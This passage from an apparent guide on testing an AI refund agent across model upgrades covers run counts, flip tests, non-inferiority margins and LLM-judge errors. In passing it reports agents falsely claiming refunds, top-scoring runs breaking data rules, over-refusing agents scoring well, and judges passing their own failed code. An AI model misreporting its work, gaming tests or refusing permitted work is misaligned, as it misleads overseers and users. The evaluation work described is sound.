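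A short, plain prompt can still fail if it relies on the old model to fill in gaps, as Tursio's did. Before changing models, the shop could read successful traces and list what the agent does without being told to, such as quoting the order number in every reply. It could add the behaviours it cares about to the prompt, or at least to the tests. OpenAI's method of removing instructions a group at a time would help it find the workarounds in the prompt.

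An agent may also inherit text that the old model wrote. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026), two small open models stored the same 48 invented histories and then answered questions from each other's records. When the records were facts in fixed fields, accuracy was almost the same whichever model had written them. With free-form notes, one model was 9.9 points more accurate using the other's notes than its own, while the other was 13.3 points less accurate. Most errors with notes came from facts that the writer had left out, which no new prompt can recover. Rewriting the notes without the original history never restored 90% of the new model's normal performance, but rebuilding them from the history did so in 34 of 48 cases when one of the models took over from the other. If the refund agent keeps notes on customers, the shop should store important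 facts in fixed fields and keep the original conversations where it can.

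## Can a test suite tell a regression from chance?

Suppose the shop has chosen a prompt for the new model and runs its tests. The old version passed 90 of 100 runs, and the new one passes 86. The new version may be worse, but an unchanged agent would show a drop this large about one time in five. The number of runs the shop needs depends on the size of the drop it wants to catch and how often it can accept a wrong answer.

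### How many runs a comparison needs

A test can raise a false alarm, which blocks a version as good as the old one, or miss a real fall in performance, which lets a worse version be released. The test's power is its chance of catching a real fall of a given size. Suppose the shop wants 90% power to catch a fall in the success rate from 90% to 80%, with a 5% false alarm rate.

The simpler case is a fixed requirement that the agent must succeed 90% of the time. The shop does $n$ runs and blocks the release if the pass rate is below a cut-off $c$. An agent with a true success rate $p$ won't pass exactly that share of its runs. Its results scatter around $p$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. In a normal distribution, 5% of results fall more than 1.645 standard deviations below the average, and 10% fall more than 1.282 above it. The cut-off therefore has to satisfy two conditions:

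$$c = 0.90 - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times0.1}{n}} \qquad c = 0.80 + 1.282\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{n}}$$

Setting them equal gives $\sqrt{n} = (1.645\times0.3 + 1.282\times0.4)/0.1 \approx 10.06$. The shop therefore needs about 100 runs and should block the release if fewer than about 85% pass.

Usually, though, the shop wants to know whether the new version is worse than the old one, and it has only measured the old one. An old version that passed 90 of 100 runs could have a true rate anywhere from about 83% to 94%. If the shop measures both versions, both uncertainties count:

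$$n = \frac{(1.645+1.282)^2\,(0.9\times0.1+0.8\times0.2)}{0.1^2} \approx 214$$

That is 214 runs of each version, or 428 in all. Smaller falls need far more:

| True fall | Runs against a fixed 90% threshold | Runs per version if the team measures both |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to 70% | 30 | 65 |
| 90% to 80% | 100 | 214 |
| 90% to 85% | 360 | 745 |
| 90% to 88% | 2,070 | 4,190 |

These numbers are for one verdict, so a team that wants a separate verdict on each scenario needs that many runs for each. Bhardwaj estimates that complex agents on expensive models cost $5–15 a run, so one check of 50 scenarios with 100 runs each would cost $25,000–75,000.

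### How much identical runs differ

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested coding agents on 500 software faults from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. They ran every combination of three open models, two harnesses and two temperature settings through the full set ten times, for 60,000 runs. The gap between a combination's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the variation.

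Small differences early in a run can determine whether it succeeds. In one pair of runs, the model produced the same first 93 tokens and then wrote "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, it looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while in the second it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point improvement with 80% power takes about nine passes through all 500 tasks with each agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. On a leaderboard where each model had one pass, a two-point lead could easily be due to chance, so a company that picks a model for that lead may not be getting the better one.

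Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, studied a single task in which an agent improves code that trains a model to predict late flights. The score is the chance that the trained model ranks a late flight above a punctual one. They ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each. Scores from identical runs typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107, which is larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' average scores. Comparisons based on three runs put the weaker pairing ahead 28–44% of the time, and telling the agents apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

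Ten of those 312 runs broke the task's rules about data, including the seven that scored highest. Anyone who kept the best-scoring run without reading the code would have kept one that broke the rules.

An agent's average score can also stay steady while its results on individual tasks change from run to run. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of one mid-range coding agent on 32 test cases. The overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but 16 of the 32 cases passed in some runs and failed in others. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another. When there are few tasks, a swing that large can decide a comparison. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example in which one configuration led another by 0.054 after one run, with a single task contributing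 an advantage of 0.300.

### Why 20 tasks run ten times are not 200 tasks

The formulas above assume that every run is as informative as a new request. A shop with 20 tasks might run each of them ten times and count 200 runs, but the repeats tell it little about requests that differ from those 20. If $N$ tasks each get $K$ runs, they are worth about this many separate tasks for estimating the agent's overall success rate:

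$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{NK}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of the variation in results that comes from some tasks being harder than others. Agent B from the first section passes every task 75% of the time, so $\rho$ is 0 and the 200 runs count as 200 independent runs. Agent A always passes the same tasks, so $\rho$ is 1 and the 200 runs count as only 20, because repeating a task always gives the same result.

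Real agents are somewhere between the two, and the figures from Bjarnason and colleagues allow a rough estimate of $\rho$. One of their agents solved 34.4% of tasks on average. If every task had been equally hard for it, its scores over ten passes would have had a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. The actual standard deviation was 1.5 points, so about half the variance came from differences between tasks and $\rho$ was about 0.5. The same calculation for a stronger agent, which solved 63.5%, gives about 0.74. At these values of $\rho$, running 20 tasks ten times gives only about as much information as running 26 to 36 separate tasks once each.

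Running both versions on the same 20 tasks helps, because a task that is hard for one version is usually hard for the other. The variance of the average difference is then

$$\frac{\tau^2}{N} + \frac{v_{\text{old}}+v_{\text{new}}}{NK}$$

where $v$ is the average of $p_t(1-p_t)$ for each version, and $\tau^2$ measures how unevenly the change affects different tasks. More runs shrink only the second term. Suppose the new model mishandles orders paid with a gift card, which make up 5% of requests. A random set of 20 tasks has a 36% chance of containing no such order, and then no number of repeats will reveal the problem. A set of 200 will almost certainly contain some.

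This also limits what the nine passes in Bjarnason and colleagues' calculation can establish. All nine used the same 500 tasks, so they can show that an agent is better on those tasks, but not how it would do on others. A team that has a fixed budget and cares about its overall pass rate should therefore spend on new tasks before repeats. It still needs repeats to find out which tasks are unsteady and to estimate pass^k.

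### Counting flips on the same tasks

Suppose the shop has 200 separate tasks and runs each version once on every task. The old version passes 160 and the new one 164. Going through the results task by task gives:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version passes** | 146 | 14 negative flips |
| **Old version fails** | 18 positive flips | 22 |

In 1947 the statistician Quinn McNemar pointed out that only the tasks on which the two versions disagree say anything about which is better. If the versions are equally good, a flip is as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. With $b$ negative and $c$ positive flips, McNemar's statistic is

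$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(14-18)^2}{32} = 0.5$$

Two equally good versions would produce a value at least this large about 48% of the time, so the shop has no real evidence that the new version is better.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, adapt the test to look only for a decline. They calculate the exact chance of getting at least $b$ negative flips out of $b+c$ if each flip is equally likely to be negative or positive. For 14 or more out of 32, that chance is 81%, which gives no sign of a decline. The test would raise an alarm at the 5% level only if at least 22 of the 32 flips were negative, a net loss of at least 12 tasks, or 6 percentage points.

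Comparing results task by task makes the test more sensitive. When the shop pairs the two results for each task, the standard error of the difference in pass rates, meaning its typical chance variation, is 2.8 points. If the shop treated the pass rates as coming from unrelated sets of tasks, the standard error would be 3.9 points, and it would need nearly twice as many tasks to get the same precision.

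If each task is run several times, the shop can calculate the difference between each task's pass rates under the two versions, then use the average and spread of the 200 differences. It shouldn't enter the runs into McNemar's test as though they were separate tasks.

Kübler and colleagues also recommend removing examples that are unlikely to flip, since they make testing more expensive without helping to detect a decline. That makes sense for testing whether a compressed copy of a model is worse than the original, which is their subject, but it is risky for an agent whose model has been replaced. The task the shop most needs to keep, the one that checks for identity verification, may never have flipped before. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026), a study of shorter test sets for one company's agent, acknowledges that it measured how well they estimate scores and rankings, not how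 well they detect regressions.

### Comparing the old version with itself

McNemar's test compares the number of negative flips with the number of positive ones, so flips caused by chance tend to cancel. A list of negative flips includes those caused by chance, and even an unchanged agent produces some, as agent B did in the first section. An agent that passes each task with probability 0.9 will show a negative flip on 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%, of tasks. On 200 tasks, that is about 18 negative flips and about 18 positive ones, more than in the shop's comparison of two different versions. A gate that allowed negative flips on at most 5% of tasks would block this unchanged agent almost every time.

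In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran the same small open model twice at temperature zero on 200 mathematics problems. The second run failed nine problems that the first had solved, and solved six that the first had failed. In three repeats of the experiment, verdicts changed on 7.5%, 8.0% and 4.5% of the problems. Most of the changes came from batching. When the researchers sent the problems one at a time instead of 64 at once, the number of changed verdicts fell from 16 to 4.

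Noise also differs between models, so the shop can't use another team's figure. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) compared two runs of a set of models and found that 221 of 4,116 results changed. Gemini 3.7 Flash had no changed results and DeepSeek V4 Flash had 32.

The remedy is to run the old version twice and count the test results that flip between the two runs, before counting the flips between the old version and the new one. One such comparison of the old version with itself may not be enough. Xu and colleagues tried a stricter rule for deciding that a model had learned to solve a new problem. When they first compared the unchanged model with itself, the rule gave no false results, but over 110 such comparisons its false rate was 5.8%.

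Even with repeated runs, it is hard to prove that one particular task got worse. Suppose the old version passes a task ten times out of ten and the new one passes it six times. For a single task, a fall this large would have about a 4% chance of occurring if nothing had changed, which suggests a regression. But in a suite of 200 tasks, each of which an unchanged agent passes 90% of the time, about one task will show a fall at least this large by luck. Under a standard correction for testing 200 tasks at once, the task would have to fall from ten passes to one to count as a regression.

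As a cheaper approach, the shop can rerun only the 14 negative flips, ten times on each version (280 runs in all), and read the traces of the tasks that still look worse on the new version. It should leave the original runs out of the new count, because it picked these tasks for having passed on the old version and failed on the new one.

### Predicting which tasks will flip

Sheng and Lu trace the idea of a negative flip to 2021, when researchers used it first for image recognition and then for language. In MUSCLE (2024), Echterhoff and colleagues tried to prevent flips by training an adapter, a small add-on that makes a new model's answers more compatible with the old one's. A company that rents its model usually can't train an adapter, but it might be able to predict which requests are at risk of a flip and send them to a person or to the old model.

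Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested whether regressions on individual test items can be predicted. They studied five updates within the same model family, such as Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, using open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They treated a sixth update, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, as a boundary case because the new model was so much stronger. The six benchmarks covered multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming.

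They compared two kinds of signal. One is a model's confidence, the probability it gives to its own answer. The other is how much the update changed the model, measured for example by how likely the old model would have been to write the new model's answer. They scored each signal by the chance that it ranks a task that flipped above one that didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

No signal was best everywhere. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions, scoring 0.82–0.85 on the larger of the two sets. On programming and the harder mathematics problems, comparing the two models most often added useful information. The old model's low confidence predicted flips fairly well on multiple-choice questions but was close to guessing on one of the programming sets, so flips weren't just the tasks that the old model had found hard.

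Those scores also depend on knowing that the old model was right, and a live system usually doesn't know that. Without that knowledge, the score for confidence fell to 0.59–0.63 on the same multiple-choice set. Sheng and Lu then tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This gave a clear net gain, of 1.8 points, for only one of the three updates they highlight, because the old model gets some requests wrong that the new one gets right.

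The shop can't use most of this yet. The signals need access to the model's internal probabilities or states, which rented models often don't expose, and the fallback needs an old model that the provider may have withdrawn. The evidence is also thin for programming, where one benchmark had only 10 to 17 flips per update. Each label came from a single answer by each model, so some flips may be due to the kind of chance variation Xu and colleagues measured. Flip rates also depend on the denominator. Sheng and Lu count only tasks that the old model passed, so the unchanged agent above would have a rate of 10% instead of 9%.

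### Showing that a new version isn't worse

The shop's 200 tasks showed no sign of a decline, but that doesn't make the new version safe to release. A test with only four tasks could never show a significant decline, however bad the new version was. Even if all four were negative flips, the result wouldn't be significant at the 5% level, because a fair coin lands heads four times in a row about 6% of the time. The shop needs positive evidence that any decline is small enough to accept.

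The shop chooses a **non-inferiority margin** in advance, which is the largest fall it would tolerate. It then calculates the lowest plausible value for the new version's score minus the old one's, and releases the new version only if that value is above minus the margin. In the example, the new version is 2 points ahead with a standard error of 2.8, so the lower limit is 2 − 1.645 × 2.8, or about −2.6 points. The new version passes if the margin is 3 points, but not if it is 2.

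*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) shows how much the choice of release rule matters. Suppose an update is truly 20 points worse, the margin is 5 points and the standard error is 10. A rule that releases the update unless the test shows significant harm will release it 56% of the time. A non-inferiority rule will release it less than 0.1% of the time. Under the first rule, testing less makes the results noisier and a bad version easier to release, so teams have an incentive to test less.

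The number of tasks needed depends on how often the two versions disagree. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a planning formula for 80% power when the versions are truly equal:

$$n = \frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\,f}{m^2}$$

Here $m$ is the margin and $f$ is the share of tasks that flip in either direction. For the shop, 32 of 200 tasks flipped, so $f$ is 16%.

| Margin | Tasks needed if 16% flip | Tasks needed if 8% flip |
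|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 100 | 50 |
| 5 points | 400 | 200 |
| 3 points | 1,100 | 550 |
| 2 points | 2,470 | 1,240 |
| 1 point | 9,890 | 4,950 |

With 200 tasks run once each, the shop can plan on a margin of about 7 points. It passed with a 3-point margin only because the new version happened to do better. Repeated runs reduce the required margin to the extent that the flips come from chance.

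Few published claims that two models are equivalent meet this standard. Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none stated a numerical margin in advance. In 145 other comparisons, the two models had exactly the same score, but in 128 of them they got different items right. Singh studied single answers from compressed models, but an agent can also pass the same number of tasks after a model change without passing the same tasks.

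A margin also allows a third verdict, **inconclusive**. A version passes if the whole plausible range is above the limit and fails if the whole range is below it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, and the team needs more runs or a human decision. Bhardwaj builds this into AgentAssay, a testing tool for agents. If the requirement is 85% success, 45 passes in 50 runs are inconclusive, because the true rate could be anywhere from about 79% to 96%. The result is still inconclusive with 90 passes in 100, but 180 in 200 are just enough to pass.

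Bhardwaj's separate rule for regressions is less sound. It declares a failure only if the fall is statistically significant and the measured fall is at least the limit $\delta$. But if $\delta$ and the true fall are both 10 points, the measured fall will be smaller than 10 about half the time. With 214 runs per version, the tool would declare a failure in about 50% of cases, not the 90% stated in Bhardwaj's theorem. About 40% would be inconclusive and 10% would pass. The tool sends inconclusive results to a person, which limits the damage, but a team that releases after an inconclusive result would let through about half of these regressions.

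### When a gate checks many categories

A team that groups its tests by risk has to combine several results, and the right way to do so depends on what each test checks. Suppose the gate blocks a release whenever any category shows a significant fall at the 5% level. With one category, a harmless update has a 5% chance of a false alarm. With ten independent categories the chance is 40%, and with twenty it is 64%. A team whose gate blocks most harmless releases will soon start ignoring it.

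The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence of harm in each category. Bhardwaj uses the Holm correction. With ten categories, the smallest p-value (the probability of a result at least this bad if nothing had changed) must be below 0.05/10 to count as a regression, the next below 0.05/9, and so on until one exceeds its limit. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5%, but makes real harm harder to find. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, one category out of 32 was slightly worse than the margin allowed. With a corrected search for harm, the update was released 99.7% of the time. This is close to a worst case because the harm barely exceeded the margin, but even with a single category, the update was released 93% of the time.

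A gate that requires every category to pass a non-inferiority test needs no such correction to keep the chance of releasing a harmful version at or below 5%. A harmful version must pass the test in the category it harms, which happens at most 5% of the time, however many other categories there are. In the same simulation, this gate released the harmful update 2.6% of the time.

Requiring a version to pass every category also makes good versions fail more often. If a good version has a 90% chance of passing each category, it has a 73% chance of passing three independent ones and a 43% chance of passing eight. When Zhang and colleagues tried their procedure on a public dataset of handwritten digits, it kept the old model every time because there was too little data to certify the new one. Keeping the old model is a safe default only while the provider still offers it. The shop is better off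 with three categories that each have enough tasks than with twenty that have too few.

Editing the prompt after a failed gate and retrying on the same tasks also causes false passes, for the same reason that held-out tasks become less reliable with repeated use. Zhang and colleagues simulated choosing among 100 harmful candidates using the same test data. At least one candidate passed in 97.5% of runs, compared with 3.0% when they corrected for the number of candidates. They therefore treat a repair after a failed gate as a new attempt that needs new data, unless the team planned for repeated attempts from the start.

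### Stopping early

A team can sometimes stop before finishing its planned runs. If the first five all fail, it has probably learned enough. But if it applies an ordinary significance test after every run and stops as soon as the result looks significant, it will get false alarms much more than 5% of the time. The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald designed in the 1940s, allows for checking after every run.

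It keeps a running score of how much better one hypothesis explains the results than the other. For the hypotheses that the agent succeeds 90% or 80% of the time, each run adds

$$\ln\frac{0.8}{0.9} \approx -0.118 \ \text{ for a pass} \qquad \ln\frac{0.2}{0.1} \approx +0.693 \ \text{ for a failure}$$

The team stops testing and accepts the agent if the score falls to $\ln(0.10/0.95) \approx -2.25$, or rejects it if the score rises to $\ln(0.90/0.05) \approx 2.89$. These limits correspond to a false-alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 10%. One failure cancels about six passes. An agent that never fails is accepted after 20 runs, and one that always fails is rejected after five.

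The test takes about 54 runs on average whether the true rate is 90% or 80%, roughly half of the 100 that a fixed test needs. (Bhardwaj gives 34 for an agent at 80%, but the formula in the same paper gives 54.) The average is highest, at nearly 80 runs, when the true rate is about 85%, and some sequences go well past 100. A team therefore needs to limit the number of runs and decide what to do if the test reaches that limit without a result. The team should also run the tasks in random order, because if the easiest come first, the test could accept a bad agent before reaching the hard ones.

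### What AgentAssay's experiments measured

Bhardwaj reports 7,605 trials of AgentAssay with five models and three scenarios (online shopping, customer support and writing code), costing $227 in total. The main claim about sequential testing is that it needed 22 trials instead of 100, a 78% reduction.

That figure comes from an easy case in which every agent in the comparison passed every trial. The test therefore stopped at the earliest possible point each time, which is why the reported variation in the number of trials is zero. Testing an agent that sometimes fails would save less, about half in the example above. The trials were also short, averaging between 106 and 561 tokens depending on the model, so they are weak evidence about agents that work through many steps.

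The second claim concerns **behavioural fingerprints**. AgentAssay turns each trace into 14 numbers, such as how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took, how long its answer was and what it cost. A statistical test then checks whether two sets of traces have different averages. Bhardwaj reports that fingerprints detected changes 86% of the time, while pass/fail testing detected none.

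But the pass rate didn't fall, so pass/fail testing had no drop to detect. Bhardwaj describes no deliberate change to the agents in this experiment and says tests with planted regressions are still being prepared. Without knowing what changed, a reader can't tell how much of the 86% is real detection and how much is false alarm.

Even a fingerprint that detects every change doesn't show whether a change is good or bad. If a new model finishes refunds in four tool calls instead of six, the fingerprint will differ whether the model has become more efficient or has stopped checking identities. The fingerprint can also miss serious harm, because an agent that refunds 150 dollars instead of 60 uses the same tools in the same number of steps.

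Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, suggest a simpler measure of change, the share of requests where two versions choose different types of outcome, such as answering, escalating or authorising an action. They warn that a nonzero value "is not itself a failure", since the new outcome may be better, and they use the measure to find requests that need inspection. Fingerprints are useful in the same way. If the new model's traces look different, someone should read a few before the release, but the decision to release should depend on whether the refunds were right.

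The largest saving claimed is 100%, from analysing recorded traces instead of running the agent. If the shop writes a new check for split refunds, it can run the check on last month's traces to find out whether the old agent ever split a refund. It can also use traces to see which tools its tests never reach. But a trace of the old model can't show what the new model will do, because the new model may take a different action at the first step. Bhardwaj accepts this, stating that a regression test needs new runs of the new version and can use stored runs only for the old one.

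For a model upgrade, stored traces can reduce the number of test runs by at most about half, and only if the team recorded enough runs of the old version on the same tasks and under the same conditions it will use for the new one.

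## Can the grader be held constant?

Every pass and failure in these calculations comes from a grader, and the statistics are valid only if it treats both versions of the agent alike. If the shop's grader wrongly passes 10% of the old model's bad replies and 30% of the new model's, the new version will look better than it is, and extra runs will only make the shop more confident in the inflated result. Freezing the grader's code doesn't prevent this, because the new model can produce outputs that nobody anticipated when writing the grader.

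### What each kind of grader misses

Checking the end state, for example by querying the payments table, takes little compute, gives the same result every time and catches an agent that reports a refund it never made. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) calls such a false report "false success" and finds that LLM judges systematically miss it.

An end-state check can't show how the agent got there. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) examined runs on τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, in which the agent reached the right state but broke a rule on the way, for example by skipping a policy check. According to *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, such runs made up 27–78% of the benchmark's reported successes. The range is approximate because language models made some of the judgements. GPT-5's hidden faults were of many kinds, while 78% of the Kimi model's concerned the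 company's policy. Changing the model can therefore change which faults the check misses, even if the pass rate stays the same.

When a task's correct end state is "nothing changed", an agent can pass by doing nothing. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an audit in which do-nothing agents passed 38% of airline booking tasks. A new model that refuses too readily would score well on such tasks. The shop's lamp task avoids this problem because a refusal passes only if the agent also leaves a case in the human queue.

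A grader can also fail a good run. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" by finding a loophole in the airline's policy, which gave the customer a better result than the test's author had foreseen. An airline might object to that result, and the shop wouldn't accept two 75-dollar refunds. Somebody has to read the trace and decide whether to change the check or close the loophole.

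Rules applied to the trace, such as one that looks for the identity check, stop working when a new model does the step in a form the rule doesn't cover. Sometimes a model's habits also interact with a fault in the test itself. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes an Anthropic engineer who was about to report a large gain by a newer model. The transcripts showed that the model habitually limited how many rows its database queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the test harness. Fixing the defect removed much of the gain.

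LLM judges can assess things that code can't, such as whether an explanation was clear, but they depend on what the team asks them. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied their company's agent for ordering food and drink. In 100 test conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects and the automated release gate flagged none. Many of the defects involved several turns, as when a customer reports a dairy allergy after filling the cart and then confirms the order.

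The judge had detected more problems than that result suggests. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote 114 notes describing trouble with the cart or the order confirmation. But it could score only intent, personalization and brand voice, so it filed 113 of them under brand voice. The gate didn't use those scores, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed or broke a fixed rule. This case is weak evidence that LLM judges can't detect such defects, but a good reason to plant a known defect and see whether the gate blocks it.

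People can judge all of this, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree with each other. A new model's fluent style may also sway them, so they shouldn't know which version wrote the output.

### Checking results instead of wording

Suppose the old model refused large refunds with "I'm unable to refund this", and the new one writes "A colleague will review your request today". A check that searches for "unable" would count every correct refusal by the new model as a regression. The remedy is to start from what the shop wants to be true after the run:

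| What the shop wants | Fragile check | Sturdier check |
|---|---|---|
| No automatic refund on a 150-dollar lamp | Reply contains "unable to refund" | No payment on the order, and one open case for it |
| Identity check before payment | `verify_identity` is the second tool call | A successful check of this customer comes before any payment |
| At most 100 dollars without approval | Each refund call is for 100 dollars or less | All unapproved payments on the order total 100 dollars or less |
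| Honest report to the customer | Reply contains "refund issued" | The outcome stated in the reply matches the payments table |

The last check needs an LLM judge, but the question is narrow and the judge has access to the database record. The first three need only code. They should also test for changes that nobody asked for, such as a refund on a different order.

A task must state everything its grader requires. Anthropic mentions tasks in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tests, that required a script but didn't specify where to save it, although the grader checked only one location. One model may happen to save the script there, while its successor saves it elsewhere and fails.

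A team can test its graders as it would any other program. Each grader should pass two correct runs that take different routes, and fail a run that does nothing and a run with a planted error. When a new model arrives, someone should read a sample of both its failed and its passed runs, because reading only the failures would find graders that are too strict but miss those that are too lenient.

### How far raters agree

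Human labels are the usual standard for checking an LLM judge, so the shop first needs to know whether two people would give the same label. The raw share of agreement can mislead. If two reviewers each pass 90% of outputs at random, they will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa removes the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}}$$

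Reviewers who agree on 91% of these outputs have a kappa of (0.91 − 0.82)/0.18, or 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Kappa suits two fixed raters who sort every item into categories. Fleiss' kappa handles three or more, and Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing ratings and scales such as 1 to 5.

Caban quotes a study by Gurram in which two human graders agreed with a kappa of 0.835. A single LLM judge reached 0.567 against human labels, and a search for expected text reached 0.049, hardly better than chance. Human agreement was lower in *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), where two researchers chose the better of two answers or called a tie. They agreed on 266 of 400 pairs, a kappa of 0.48. If the shop's reviewers disagree that often about whether a reply is "polite", the shop should rewrite the criterion before concluding that the judge is at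 fault.

Caban reviewed 55 papers on agent evaluation from 2022 to 2026 and found that 26 (47%) reported no agreement statistic that corrects for chance. Caban coded the papers first, and three language models from different companies then coded them independently. The four raters had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.834 on which statistic each paper reported.

The count is therefore fairly dependable for these papers, but it isn't an estimate of the rate across the field, because Caban picked papers to cover known kinds of failure. Some of the 26 also grade with fixed code, which leaves no second rater to compare, though their authors could still have checked the code's verdicts against human ones. Caban's larger claim, that about 80% of the papers used agreement statistics wrongly, incompletely or not at all, is much less dependable. The four raters' figures ranged from 60.7% to 84.4%, and the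 language models supported 8–10% of their answers with quotations that don't appear in the papers.

Caban proposes an agreement of at least 0.80 for scores that decide a release. That target is sensible, but it's a convention, and the shop can't tell from it how far a judge's errors distort the pass rate.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

To work that out, the shop needs two error rates from outputs that people have labelled. The true-positive rate $t$ is the share of good outputs that the judge passes, and the false-positive rate $f$ is the share of bad outputs that it passes. If the agent's true success rate is $\theta$, the judge will pass

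$$\text{observed rate} = t\,\theta + f\,(1-\theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{\text{observed rate} - f}{t - f}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models and adds a confidence interval.

In Verint's migration study, the judge had a true-positive rate of 0.905 and a false-positive rate of 0.375 on the internal test set. Suppose a judge with those rates passes 80% of the old model's outputs and 85% of the new one's. The last two rows show what happens if it is more lenient towards the new model's mistakes:

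| Version | Observed rate | False-positive rate | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 80% | 0.375 | 80% |
| New model | 85% | 0.375 | 90% |
| New model | 85% | 0.50 | 86% |
| New model | 85% | 0.63 | 80% |

With equal error rates, the 5-point lead understates a true gain of more than 9 points. At a false-positive rate of 0.50, the true gain is about 6 points, and at 0.63 there is none. The judge's model and prompt could be identical in all four rows.

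This is a weakness in Verint's method, because Casey and colleagues label outputs once for each test set and reuse the error rates for every model. They drew the labelled outputs from all their candidates together, so the false-positive rate of 0.375 is a kind of average. It is also imprecise, with a 90% interval from 0.19 to 0.58. The published figures fit a sample with only 14 wrong answers, of which the judge passed five. Over that interval, an observed rate of 85% could mean a true rate between 83% and 92%. Their analysis allows for the small sample but not for a false-positive rate that differs between models. The same judge's false-positive rate on HotpotQA was 0.10, so the rate depends on what the judge is grading.

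*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting two models' scores with the same judge error rates can make the comparison between them much less accurate. Two judges graded answers by two small open models to questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. One judge's raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. The judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, but did better with Qwen's.

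The correction made things worse because it divides by $t - f$. When the judge barely separates good from bad, that difference is small and any mistake in the error rates is magnified. If a gate passes everything, like the one on the ordering agent, $t$ and $f$ are both 1 and the formula divides by zero. Fiedler's biology example is severe, with small models and poor judges. But in mathematics, where the judges did better and the two models were practically tied, the shared correction still showed a clear difference.

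The shop therefore needs people to label some of the new model's own outputs. Fiedler got better results by starting from those labels and using the judge only to adjust them:

$$\hat\theta = \text{human pass rate} + \lambda\,(\text{judge's rate on other outputs} - \text{judge's rate on labelled outputs})$$

The weight $\lambda$ falls towards zero as the judge gets worse, so the estimate moves towards the human result. In the biology case this method put Gemma ahead, though by 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

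A judge is harder to check when the agent makes few mistakes. If the new agent is right 86% of the time, 100 labelled outputs will include only about 14 wrong ones. If the judge passes seven of those, its false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. The shop would do better to use database checks to verify that money moved correctly, and use the judge for tone and clarity, where a rough estimate is enough.

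### Judges and their own model family

One likely reason for error rates to differ between models is that a judge may favour outputs from its own model family. This matters if the shop moves its agent from a GPT model to a Claude model and has Claude grade both.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers with the models' names hidden. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges did. The gap was 2.94 positions for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.32 for the smallest Qwen model. Removing the list of criteria hardly changed the average gap, and showing the models' names reduced it by only 0.09. Judges also ranked longer answers higher, so a new model could gain simply by writing more.

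The review by physicians was incomplete, so the study can't show whether each judge overrated its own answer or the others underrated it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) avoided that problem by using yes-or-no criteria that a program can verify. On coding problems, most of the twelve judges were more likely to mark a failed test as passed when the code was their own. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to do so, but it judged 97% of tests correctly overall, and a ratio can become very large when errors are rare. On a set of simple writing instructions, the bias was statistically clear for only two judges. A majority vote among five judges from different model families reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

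A judge's bias toward its own outputs can extend to other models in its family. Awuni and colleagues tested four older families of open models, using judges that were never given their own outputs. Each family's answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge in the same family than from the other judges.

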